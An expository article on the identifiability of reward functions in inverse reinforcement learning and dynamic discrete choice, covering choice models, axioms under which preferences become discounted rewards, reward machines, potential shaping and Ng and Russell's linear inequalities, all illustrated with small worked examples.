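# Identifiability of reward functions from observed choices in sequential decision problems

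## What does it mean to identify a reward function from choices?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour over time. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer supplies a reward function (a rule that gives a number to each step the agent takes) and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function from the behaviour. Econometricians study almost the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives examples from both fields: a labour economist watches workers choose between job offers, a health economist wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, and an engineer has recordings of expert helicopter pilots. They can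 all observe situations, choices and consequences, but not rewards. Identifiability concerns how much of the reward function could be determined from such a record, even if it were infinitely long.

Control theorists and economists studied this question before machine learning researchers did. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started with a rule for steering a system and sought to "find all performance indices for which this control law is optimal". He solved the problem for linear systems with quadratic losses and a single control variable. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), and in 1978 Thomas Sargent studied a version in which firms' demand for labour unfolds over time. In 1987 John Rust extended the standard statistical model of one-off choices to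 sequences of choices, and the field of dynamic discrete choice developed from his work. Russell (1998) brought the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described the set of all reward functions that make an observed behaviour optimal. They found that this set is large, which they called "degeneracy", and proposed rules of thumb for choosing one reward function from it.

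### Sequential decision problems

Suppose an agent is always in one of two states, Home or Work. At each step it can take one of two actions, staying where it is or moving to the other state, and both actions always succeed. In other problems the result of an action is uncertain, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the chance that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The states, actions and transition probabilities make up the environment. When these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, the setting of nearly all the theory.

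A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state and action. Some authors let it depend on the next state as well. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$G = r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward one step away is worth nine tenths of the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Using a discounted sum to represent what the agent cares about is already an assumption about its preferences.

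A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. Its value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

Much of the inverse problem's difficulty comes from having to recover only the first term on the right-hand side of this equation, the immediate reward, when an agent that looks ahead chooses by the sum of that reward and the discounted value of wherever the action leads. Cao and colleagues call separating immediate from future rewards the fundamental challenge of the field.

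A reward of 1 for staying at Home and 0 for everything else illustrates the forward calculation. The best plan is to go Home and stay there. The optimal value function $V^*$ is then 10 at Home and 9 at Work, because an agent starting at Work spends one step without reward getting Home. The optimal Q-function $Q^*$ is 10 for staying at Home and 8.1 for leaving; at Work, it is 9 for moving and 8.1 for staying.

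### Three models of choice

Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour requires a choice model, which is an assumed rule for how the reward function produces that behaviour. Most of the literature uses one of three choice models.

An optimal agent takes only actions with the highest $Q^*$. Usually each state has only one such action, so the policy is deterministic. Most data don't fit such a policy well. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that different people in the same observed state typically choose differently, which a model that permits only one action per state cannot explain.

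A Boltzmann-rational agent takes better actions more often, by the formula

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^*(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^*(s,a')/\lambda\big)}.$$

This formula is a softmax, and the number $\lambda > 0$ sets how noisy the agent's choices are. Ramachandran and Amir used this model in 2007 to compute a probability distribution over reward functions. Oddly, $Q^*$ is the return from acting optimally after the present step, even though the agent will keep choosing noisily. Rawat and Rust therefore interpret the noise as error in optimisation.

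An entropy-regularised agent is random on purpose. It maximises expected return plus a bonus, $\lambda$ times the entropy of its policy in each state it visits. Entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The best policy for this objective is again a softmax, but of a different Q-function, often called the soft one, which takes the agent's future randomness into account:

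$$Q_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_\lambda(s'), \qquad V_\lambda(s) = \lambda \log \sum_{a} \exp\big(Q_\lambda(s,a)/\lambda\big).$$

Such an agent takes every action with positive probability. Its behaviour approaches that of an optimal agent as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, and approaches uniformly random choice as $\lambda$ grows.

The invented reward, with $\lambda = 1$ for the two noisy agents, gives three different policies:

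| Choice model | Probability of staying at Home | Probability of staying at Work |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Entropy-regularised | 0.84 | 0.33 |

The two noisy agents differ only slightly here, but an analyst who assumes the wrong one will infer a slightly wrong reward even with perfect data.

Econometricians derive the entropy-regularised policy from a different model, in which the agent never randomises. Before each choice, the agent learns of a private shock to the payoff of each action, such as a headache or a sudden errand, and then takes the action that is best with the shocks included. The choices look random to the analyst, who cannot see the shocks. Kang proves that if the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with mean zero and unit scale, the resulting behaviour is exactly that of an entropy-regularised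 agent with $\lambda = 1$ and the same reward and discount factor. The analyst therefore cannot distinguish the two models from any record of states and actions, however long. Rawat and Rust prefer the model with shocks, since they see no clear reason why a person should care about the entropy of a policy. The choice of model affects what the recovered numbers mean but not the algebra. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, notes more generally that two methods may produce the same policy while giving different meanings to reward and noise.

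### Identification and estimation

An analyst with a short record of an agent's choices is uncertain about its reward function for two reasons. The first is sampling error. Forty observed choices give only a rough idea of how often the agent stays at Home, and estimation concerns how fast this error shrinks as data accumulate. The second is that several reward functions might produce exactly the same behaviour, so some uncertainty would remain even if the record were endless. Identification concerns this second problem, which Rawat (2026) describes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* as whether data can distinguish the true model from observationally equivalent alternatives.

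Cao and colleagues separate the statistical problem from the mathematical one. If an agent visits a state infinitely often, the frequencies of its actions there converge to its policy, and counting the transitions recovers their probabilities in the same way. An entropy-regularised agent visits every state and takes every action there infinitely often, provided that some sequence of actions leads from each state to every other. An infinite record therefore determines the policy and the environment, and the remaining problem is purely mathematical. Rawat and Rust formulate it as whether the function that maps the discount factor, the reward and the transition probabilities to a policy has an inverse.

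Estimation results can look stronger than they are when a reader forgets the distinction. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies entropy-regularised agents whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. It proves a bound on the squared error in the estimated weights that falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observed trajectories. The error measure counts errors in the weights more heavily in directions where the fit to the data worsens more sharply. A change in the reward that leaves behaviour the same does not worsen the fit, so an error in that direction adds nothing to the measured error, and the theorem covers only the part of the reward that behaviour can reveal.

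Careful statistical work therefore settles identification before estimation. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes all the rewards that share a policy, then imposes a normalisation that picks out one of them to estimate. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also defines its target in advance, as the reward selected by a least-squares criterion. Either choice makes the estimation problem well posed, but the selected reward may still differ from the agent's actual reward.

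*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a useful way to describe what remains unknown. For a fixed environment, discount factor and choice model, let $f(R)$ be the data that an agent with reward function $R$ would generate in the limit. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ belong to the same group exactly when $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$. Unlimited data are enough to determine which group contains the true reward function, but not which member of the group it is. Often a set of transformations describes the groups, meaning that two reward functions belong together exactly when some transformation in the set turns one into the other. The data then identify the reward function up to those transformations.

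Adding a constant is the simplest case. If the reward at every step rises by $c$, every return rises by $c/(1-\gamma)$ whatever the agent does, so the differences in return between policies stay the same and all three kinds of agent behave as before. Identifying the reward up to a constant is enough for most purposes, but the choices of one agent in one environment usually leave far more undetermined. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* restricts the claim that constants are harmless to problems in which the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled, because a traveller who can end the trip has a reason to prolong it if every step earns a bonus.

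### Why the reward and not only the behaviour

If the environment will never change, an analyst who wants to predict or copy an agent needs only its policy. Imitation learning methods in machine learning estimate the policy directly, as do "reduced-form" models in economics. The main reason to identify the reward function as well is that the environment may change. Cao and colleagues appeal to the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's "optimal decision rules vary systematically" with the circumstances they face, so a model fitted to behaviour under one government policy will predict poorly under another. Suppose that half of all attempts to leave Home begin to fail. The analyst can no longer predict what the agent will do from a table of how often it used to stay. But with the agent's reward function and a choice model, the analyst can solve the problem again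 using the new transition probabilities.

Denmark's tax on new cars is one example. It had been among the world's highest for so long, and had varied so little, that past data held almost no evidence about what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what would happen under other taxes. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Rawat and Rust grant that reduced-form models can also make some such predictions when past policies have varied enough, but these models cannot measure welfare, because that requires knowing people's preferences.

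Engineers have a similar motive. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports Russell's argument that a reward function transfers better than a policy, because even a slight change in the environment's noise can make a learned policy unusable while the reward function still applies. Sometimes the reward itself is of interest, as when someone wants to learn a person's preferences, an application that Ramachandran and Amir mention.

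In all these uses, an analyst who has recovered a reward function that fits past choices may still predict wrongly, because two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour today can lead to different behaviour after the environment changes. Cao and colleagues therefore insist on finding the specific reward the agent faces. For the same reason, a perfect fit to past choices is weak evidence of having found it.

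### The Home and Work example

The two-state environment is small enough to work through by hand. Drop the invented reward, and let the agent be entropy-regularised with discount factor 0.9 and entropy weight $\lambda = 1$. An endless record shows the following policy:

| State | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Work | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The analyst knows the environment, the discount factor, the choice model and the entropy weight. Setting the weight to 1 fixes the unit of reward, because doubling both the reward function and the weight would not change the policy. The analyst has to infer four unknown rewards, for staying and for moving in each place, from two independent probabilities in the record.

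## When can preferences over whole histories be written as a sum of rewards?

The analyst in the Home and Work example has four rewards to infer and assumes that they can represent what the agent wants, which may be wrong. For example, if an agent dislikes only being at Work for three steps in a row, no reward for staying or moving can represent that preference, because the state and action at the third step are the same as at the second. Reinforcement learning researchers usually rely on what Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward.

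The hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is only a pattern of behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that any deterministic policy is optimal if we assign a reward of +1 to each action it takes and −1 to every other action. But such a reward doesn't show how the agent ranks the alternatives it rejected, so it doesn't help predict what the agent will do when the environment changes. The harder question is when a reward function can represent an agent's ranking of everything that might happen to it.

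### One number for each history

A history is a finite trajectory. Because actions often have uncertain results, an agent chooses between lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C (transitivity). If it ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B (continuity). If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and any lottery C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds (independence).

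An agent satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ over histories such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for its zero and unit, so we can set the utility of the best history to 1 and the worst to 0. The utility of any other history is then the probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between that history and a gamble that yields the best history with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise.

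*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that some sensible-looking goals fail at this stage, because goals with a constraint can violate independence. Suppose a courier wants the highest expected earnings that keep expected accidents within a limit. Plan A earns 1 and is exactly at the limit, plan B earns 3 but exceeds the limit by 1, and plan C earns nothing and is 1 below it. The courier prefers A to B. That preference reverses if A and B are each replaced by a fair coin toss between that plan and C. The gamble with B earns 1.5 on average and just meets the limit, while the gamble with A earns only 0.5.

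An agent can satisfy all four axioms without having a reward function of the usual kind. In the Home and Work environment, 1,024 different histories of ten steps start from Home, and the axioms allow each of them a utility unrelated to the rest. Bowling and colleagues note that one can always define the reward of a step as the utility it adds to the history so far, $u(h \cdot x) - u(h)$, where $h \cdot x$ is the history $h$ followed by the step $x$. These rewards add up correctly by construction, but they depend on everything that has happened since the start, so computing them requires a complete memory.

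Time separability reduces the 1,024 numbers to four. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, call the value of a history time-separable if it is a "simple combination" of the rewards and costs at each stage and the combining rule, usually a sum, is the same at every stage. They describe the assumption as restrictive. The economist Kochov writes that the standard model of choice over time, which assumes time separability, gives tractable preferences and strong predictions, but that a growing number of empirical findings are hard to fit to it.

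### Two dinners

Suppose someone eats either curry or pasta on each of two evenings, and prefers any varied pair of dinners to any repeated pair. A utility of 1 for variety and 0 for repetition represents these preferences, so they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Now suppose that a sum of daily rewards represented them too, with $r_1$ for the first evening and $r_2$ for the second. Then

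$$r_1(\text{curry}) + r_2(\text{pasta}) > r_1(\text{curry}) + r_2(\text{curry}),$$
$$r_1(\text{pasta}) + r_2(\text{curry}) > r_1(\text{pasta}) + r_2(\text{pasta}).$$

Adding the two inequalities puts the same four numbers on both sides, so their sum would have to be greater than itself, which means no daily rewards fit these preferences. Discounting doesn't help, because the second evening's rewards could already differ from the first's in any way.

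An analyst could easily miss this problem. If the diner alternates between curry and pasta for years, each dish makes up half of the record. An analyst who models this as a problem with one state and an entropy-regularised agent will infer equal rewards for the two dishes and conclude that the diner is indifferent between them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn users of inverse reinforcement learning about this kind of error, since a fitted reward function may be inadequate unless the agent's preferences are known to have the right structure.

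### Axioms that yield rewards

Economists were the first to describe that structure. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, considered preferences over endless programmes of consumption, without lotteries, and showed that a few simple postulates imply impatience for broad classes of programmes. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, restate the two main axioms. The first is a form of separability, which means that trade-offs between today and tomorrow do not depend on what comes later. The second is stationarity, which means that if two programmes begin with the same item, deleting it and moving everything else one period earlier leaves their ranking unchanged.

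Roughly, separability makes the value of a programme a sum with one term for each period. Stationarity then requires the sum that starts tomorrow to rank programmes in the same way as the sum that starts today, which is possible only if each period's term is the previous period's term multiplied by a fixed number, the discount factor. The diner's preferences violate stationarity. The diner prefers curry then pasta to curry then curry, so removing the shared first curry should leave pasta preferred to curry. But the diner also prefers pasta then curry to pasta then pasta, and removing the shared first pasta should leave curry preferred to pasta.

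An unintended consequence of Koopmans's proof was that utility had to be bounded. Bleichrodt and colleagues removed this restriction by admitting only programmes whose remote future has little effect on preferences. They also consider stationarity the axiom most open to empirical challenge, and violations of it led economists to hyperbolic discounting.

Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, added lotteries. He assumed stationarity and that preferences over risky futures do not depend on what the agent consumes now. Under these assumptions, the utility of consuming $c$ today and then following programme $y$ is $v(c) + B(c)\,U(y)$, where the discount factor $B(c)$ may vary with today's consumption. To make the discount factor constant, he needed one more axiom, that preferences over risky consumption in the first two periods do not depend on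 later consumption.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derived a similar form for Markov decision processes. Under their axiom of memorylessness, the agent can ignore how it reached a state when it compares lotteries over what happens next. Each step $x$ then has a reward $r(x)$ and a positive multiplier $m(x)$ that scales the value of everything after it. The past can therefore make a preference between two futures stronger or weaker, but cannot reverse it. A plain sum requires a stronger axiom, additivity, under which the past cannot change the strength of the preference either. Someone who still prefers good restaurants to bad ones after a lavish holiday, but now cares less about the difference, satisfies memorylessness and violates additivity.

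Bowling and colleagues replace these conditions with a single axiom in which the discount appears explicitly. Write $x \cdot A$ for the lottery $A$ with the step $x$ placed before every history in it. Temporal $\gamma$-Indifference holds if, for every step $x$ and all lotteries $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(x)}\,(x\cdot A) + \frac{\gamma(x)}{1+\gamma(x)}\,B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma(x)}\,(x\cdot B) + \frac{\gamma(x)}{1+\gamma(x)}\,A,$$

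where $\sim$ means indifference and $\gamma(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. Each side is a toss of the same weighted coin. On the left, heads gives $A$ delayed by $x$, and tails gives $B$ at once; on the right, $A$ and $B$ change places. When $\gamma(x) = 1$ the coin is fair, and the agent does not mind which of the two it has to wait for. When $\gamma(x) = 0.9$, heads has probability 10/19. In effect the axiom means that putting $x$ in front of two lotteries multiplies the difference in their worth by $\gamma(x)$.

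Their theorem is that an agent satisfies this axiom and the four of von Neumann and Morgenstern exactly when some reward function $r$ gives

$$u(x \cdot h) = r(x) + \gamma(x)\,u(h)$$

for every step $x$ and history $h$, with a utility of zero for the empty history, in which nothing happens. They have checked the theorem in Lean, a computer proof assistant.

The proof that the axioms yield a reward takes only a few lines. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies a utility function, whose zero one may place at the empty history. Define $r(x)$ as the utility of the history that consists of $x$ alone. Now apply Temporal $\gamma$-Indifference with $A$ equal to the history $h$ and $B$ equal to the empty history. Indifferent lotteries have equal expected utility, so after multiplying both sides by $1+\gamma(x)$,

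$$u(x\cdot h) + \gamma(x)\cdot 0 = r(x) + \gamma(x)\,u(h),$$

which is the required equation. Applying it repeatedly to a history of three steps gives

$$u(x_1 x_2 x_3) = r(x_1) + \gamma(x_1)\,r(x_2) + \gamma(x_1)\gamma(x_2)\,r(x_3).$$

If $\gamma(x)$ is the same for every step, this is the ordinary discounted return. Steps where $\gamma(x)$ is zero end an episode.

With unlimited access to the agent's preferences, one could calculate both functions. The reward of a step is the utility of taking it once. If that reward is not zero, the discount is one less than the ratio of the utility of taking the step twice to the utility of taking it once. With the invented reward of the previous section, staying at Home once is worth 1 and staying twice is worth 1.9, so the discount factor is 0.9.

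Bowling and colleagues also show that memorylessness is equivalent to their axiom with the discount allowed to exceed 1, and that additivity is the case in which the discount always equals 1.

| Condition added to expected utility | Worth of step $x$ followed by history $h$ |
|---|---|
| None | Any number |
| Memorylessness | $r(x) + m(x)\,u(h)$, with $m(x)$ positive |
| Temporal $\gamma$-Indifference | $r(x) + \gamma(x)\,u(h)$, with $\gamma(x)$ from 0 to 1 |
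| Additivity | $r(x) + u(h)$ |

The diner's preferences fit only the top row. The diner prefers pasta for the second dinner after eating curry, and curry after eating pasta. Under memorylessness, the first dinner can only multiply the difference in value between the two dishes by a positive number, which cannot reverse the preference. The diner's preferences therefore violate memorylessness, and so also violate the stronger conditions.

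In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) objects to starting from preferences over histories. People often judge what happened partly by what might have happened instead. The value of a history then depends on the lottery it came from, which makes the independence axiom doubtful. He prefers to start from preferences over prospects, where a prospect is everything that might follow from a given state under a given policy. He assumes von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and dynamic consistency, which requires today's preferences about tomorrow's actions to agree with tomorrow's. From these he derives the same form, an immediate reward plus a discounted future. The result therefore does not depend on treating histories as the basic objects, although it still depends on independence.

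### Adding memory to the state

The diner's preferences become separable if the state includes yesterday's dinner. A reward of 1 for eating something different from yesterday, and 0 otherwise, then represents them exactly. Boutilier and colleagues stress that separability depends on how one represents a problem. Their example is an office robot that should tidy a laboratory as soon as possible after nine o'clock and never leave mail waiting for more than ten minutes. No reward based only on the robot's location, the tidiness of the room and the presence of mail fits these goals. Adding the time of day and the age of the mail to the state restores separability, but it increases the number of states and makes the actions harder to describe.

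The number of states can grow quickly as the state records more of the past. Remembering the last dinner from a menu of two dishes takes three states, including one for the first evening, when there is no earlier dinner. Remembering the last six dinners from a menu of ten dishes takes a million. This makes identification much harder, because the analyst must observe behaviour in every state. If the state records too little of the past, no reward function fits the agent's preferences. If it records the whole history, the analyst can fit any utility function over histories, but each extra step adds new rewards to infer.

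### Goals with different discount factors

Memory can be necessary even when each of an agent's goals, taken alone, has an ordinary reward function. Pitis gives the example of a procrastinator who can work or play each day. Play brings a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, since its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work brings 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives each plan a value:

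| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the same table applies tomorrow, so the procrastinator plays again and ends up always playing, which they rank last of the four plans. An analyst who saw only these choices would infer that play has the higher reward.

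Pitis proves that the difficulty is general. He assumes that the preferences for each goal and the combined preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms and dynamic consistency, and that two prospects equally good for every goal are equally good overall. A theorem by John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights. But with each step into the future, each goal's value is multiplied by its own discount factor, while the combined value is multiplied by a single factor, so the weights can stay fixed only if all these factors are equal. When they differ, no reward function on the original states represents the combined preferences.

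The solution is to make the weights depend on the past by multiplying each goal's weight by its discount factor after every step. After one day the procrastinator's weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again and then working is now worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, and working from now on is worth 2.70, so the procrastinator starts work as planned. The state needs only one extra number for each goal, rather than a full record of the past. Pitis raises the objection that this binds the agent forever to the preferences of its first day. He suggests letting the influence of old preferences fade gradually, which makes the agent somewhat less consistent.

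### Inferring the memory from behaviour

An analyst usually does not know what an agent remembers. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, try to infer it from behaviour, using reward machines. A reward machine is a small automaton whose current node records progress on a task. Each state of the environment has a label, such as "pickup point". When the agent enters a state, that state's label determines both the reward and the machine's next node. The environment and the machine together form an ordinary Markov decision process, and Shehab and colleagues assume that the agent acting in it is entropy-regularised. The analyst knows the environment and the probability of each action after every sequence of states, but not the rewards, the labels or the nodes.

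If the agent acts differently in the same state after two different pasts, those pasts must have left the machine in different nodes. For example, the machine for someone who mostly eats pasta after curry, and curry after pasta, must have at least two nodes. Each such pair of pasts rules out some machines, and a program that solves logical constraints lists those that remain.

Shehab and colleagues prove that, with $|S|$ states and machines of at most $u_{\max}$ nodes, pasts longer than $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ steps rule out no additional candidates. When the true machine and a candidate run side by side, there are at most $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ combinations of a state and two nodes. A longer past must therefore visit some combination twice, and cutting out the loop between those visits doesn't change where either machine ends up.

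In one experiment, a simulated robot patrolled four rooms in order on a grid of sixteen cells. From pasts of up to nine steps, the method found 36 machines, all identical to the true one except for the names of their nodes and labels. The proven bound for a machine with four nodes is 256 steps, far more than this experiment needed. Even so, the nine-step data contained about 414 million informative pairs of pasts and took up nearly 25 gigabytes. A version that chose which pasts to ask about needed under 300,000 pairs. With its larger sample of candidate machines, it reached the correct set in 96.6% of 30 trials by a depth of thirteen steps.

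These are small problems with exactly known action probabilities, and Shehab and colleagues present them as groundwork for a practical method. They also point out that agents may need memory because they cannot see their whole situation. Their method attributes all memory to the task, so an analyst using it could mistake a robot with poor sensors for one with a complicated goal. After finding the machine, the analyst still has to infer the rewards attached to it, which is the original identification problem on a larger set of states.

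### How the total is divided among the steps

Suppose that an agent's preferences do have the right structure, so that a discounted sum of rewards represents them. The sum still does not determine how much of the total belongs to each step. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace the reward by

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

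This is potential shaping. Over the first $n$ steps of a trajectory, the added terms contribute

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because each step adds the discounted potential of the state it leads to, and the next step subtracts the same amount. If $\Phi$ is bounded and the discount factor is below 1, the remaining term $\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)$ goes to zero as $n$ grows. The new return is therefore the old return minus $\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies by expected return from a given starting state stays the same.

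The invented reward of the previous section paid 1 for staying at Home. Setting the potential to 10 at Home and 0 at Work turns it into a system of tolls. Setting it to 10 at Home and 9 at Work, the optimal values of the two states, turns it into a system of fines:

| Step | Original reward | Tolls | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at Home | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave Home | 0 | −10 | −1.9 |
| Stay at Work | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
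| Go Home | 0 | 9 | 0 |

As descriptions of motives, these reward functions are very different. The original agent enjoys being at Home, the second cares only about arriving and leaving, and the third gets nothing for doing well and is penalized for every mistake. Yet all three rank the endless trajectories from either starting state in the same order.

Programmers often add rewards to guide a learning algorithm, but a careless bonus can make the wrong behaviour optimal. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for each step towards a goal and loses nothing for steps away from it may do best by going back and forth. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential shaping to avoid this problem. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping rewards of the form above never change which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other transformation,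 apart from rescaling the reward, can make a bad policy look optimal in some environment. In a particular known environment, more transformations may be harmless, and Skalse and colleagues later characterised the full set that preserves optimal policies.

Adding a constant $k$ to every reward is the special case in which every state has the potential $-k/(1-\gamma)$. In Epstein's theorem for infinite programmes, the reward $v(c)$ is likewise unique only up to a change of unit and the addition of a multiple of $1 - B(c)$. A constant potential adds such a multiple when the discount factor $B(c)$ varies with $c$.

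In the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, by contrast, the reward is unique up to its unit, because their agent is assumed to also rank histories that stop after a few steps, and for those the term $\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)$ does not vanish. An agent with the original reward would rather spend one step at Home, with nothing after it, than have nothing happen at all, whereas an agent with the tolls or the fines would be indifferent. People can answer such questions about finite histories, but an agent in an endless decision problem never faces them. As Pitis observes, it "only ever chooses between prospects originating in the same state", and the rewards in all three columns of the table give the same ranking of those prospects.

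## What does the behaviour of a perfectly optimal agent reveal?

The behaviour of a perfectly optimal agent reveals which prospects it ranks highest, but not how it ranks the rest or how much better the best action is than the others. Even an unlimited record of its behaviour therefore yields mostly inequalities between returns.

### Inequalities for a reward that depends only on the state

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell considered rewards $R(s)$ that depend only on the state. The analyst knows the environment, the discount factor and the action $\pi(s)$ that the agent takes in each state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, starts the derivation from Bellman's optimality condition: a policy is optimal exactly when no one-step deviation from it raises the return. So for every state $s$ and action $a$,

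$$R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

The reward $R(s)$ cancels because the agent receives it whichever action it takes. Optimality then requires only that the observed action lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to.

These values depend on the unknown reward. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix whose row for state $s$ contains the transition probabilities under the observed action, and $P_a$ the matrix for taking action $a$ everywhere. Since $V^\pi = R + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi$, the value function is $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Substituting this gives Ng and Russell's result:

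$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The inequality must hold in every row, and $R$ is its only unknown, so each rejected action in each state gives one linear inequality in $R$.

Suppose the agent in the Home and Work example always goes Home and stays there, with a discount factor of 0.9. The value of Home is $10R(\text{Home})$, and the value of Work is $R(\text{Work}) + 9R(\text{Home})$. In both states, the observed action leads to Home and the rejected one leads to Work, so both inequalities reduce to $R(\text{Home}) \ge R(\text{Work})$. The analyst learns that Home is at least as good as Work, but not how large the difference is.

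The solutions form a cone, so multiplying a solution by a positive number or adding two solutions gives another solution. The cone always contains every constant reward, because a constant reward makes all states equally valuable and no action better than another. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with a constant reward may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent whose reward varies. A method that always recognised a constant reward would therefore have to misjudge some agent whose reward varies. For this reason, they require a method to be right only when the true reward is not constant.

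Even if constant rewards are excluded, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Suppose an agent in a maze takes a shortest path to a square $x$ from wherever it starts. A reward at $x$ alone would explain this. A large reward at $x$ and a smaller one at another square $y$ would also explain it, if the agent passes through $y$ whenever some shortest path to $x$ includes $y$.

### Choosing a reward by its margin

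Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed actions win most clearly. As Amin and Singh state the rule, the analyst maximises

$$\sum_{s} \left[\,\min_{a \neq \pi(s)} \big(P_\pi(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \;-\; \lambda\,|R(s)|\,\right]$$

over the solutions within some fixed bounds, where $P_\pi(s)$ and $P_a(s)$ are the rows for state $s$. The first term measures how far the observed action beats its closest rival. The second favours rewards that are zero in most states, and here $\lambda$ is the weight of that penalty, not the noise level of an agent.

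For the agent that goes Home, the expression equals $2\big(R(\text{Home}) - R(\text{Work})\big) - \lambda\big(|R(\text{Home})| + |R(\text{Work})|\big)$. When $\lambda$ is below 2, the rule assigns 1 to Home and −1 to Work if rewards must lie between −1 and 1, or 1 to Home and 0 to Work if they must lie between 0 and 1. When $\lambda$ is above 2, it assigns zero to both, which does not explain why the agent goes Home. The agent behaves the same way in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the analyst's choice of bounds and $\lambda$. The rule would assign the same rewards to an agent that only slightly prefers Home.

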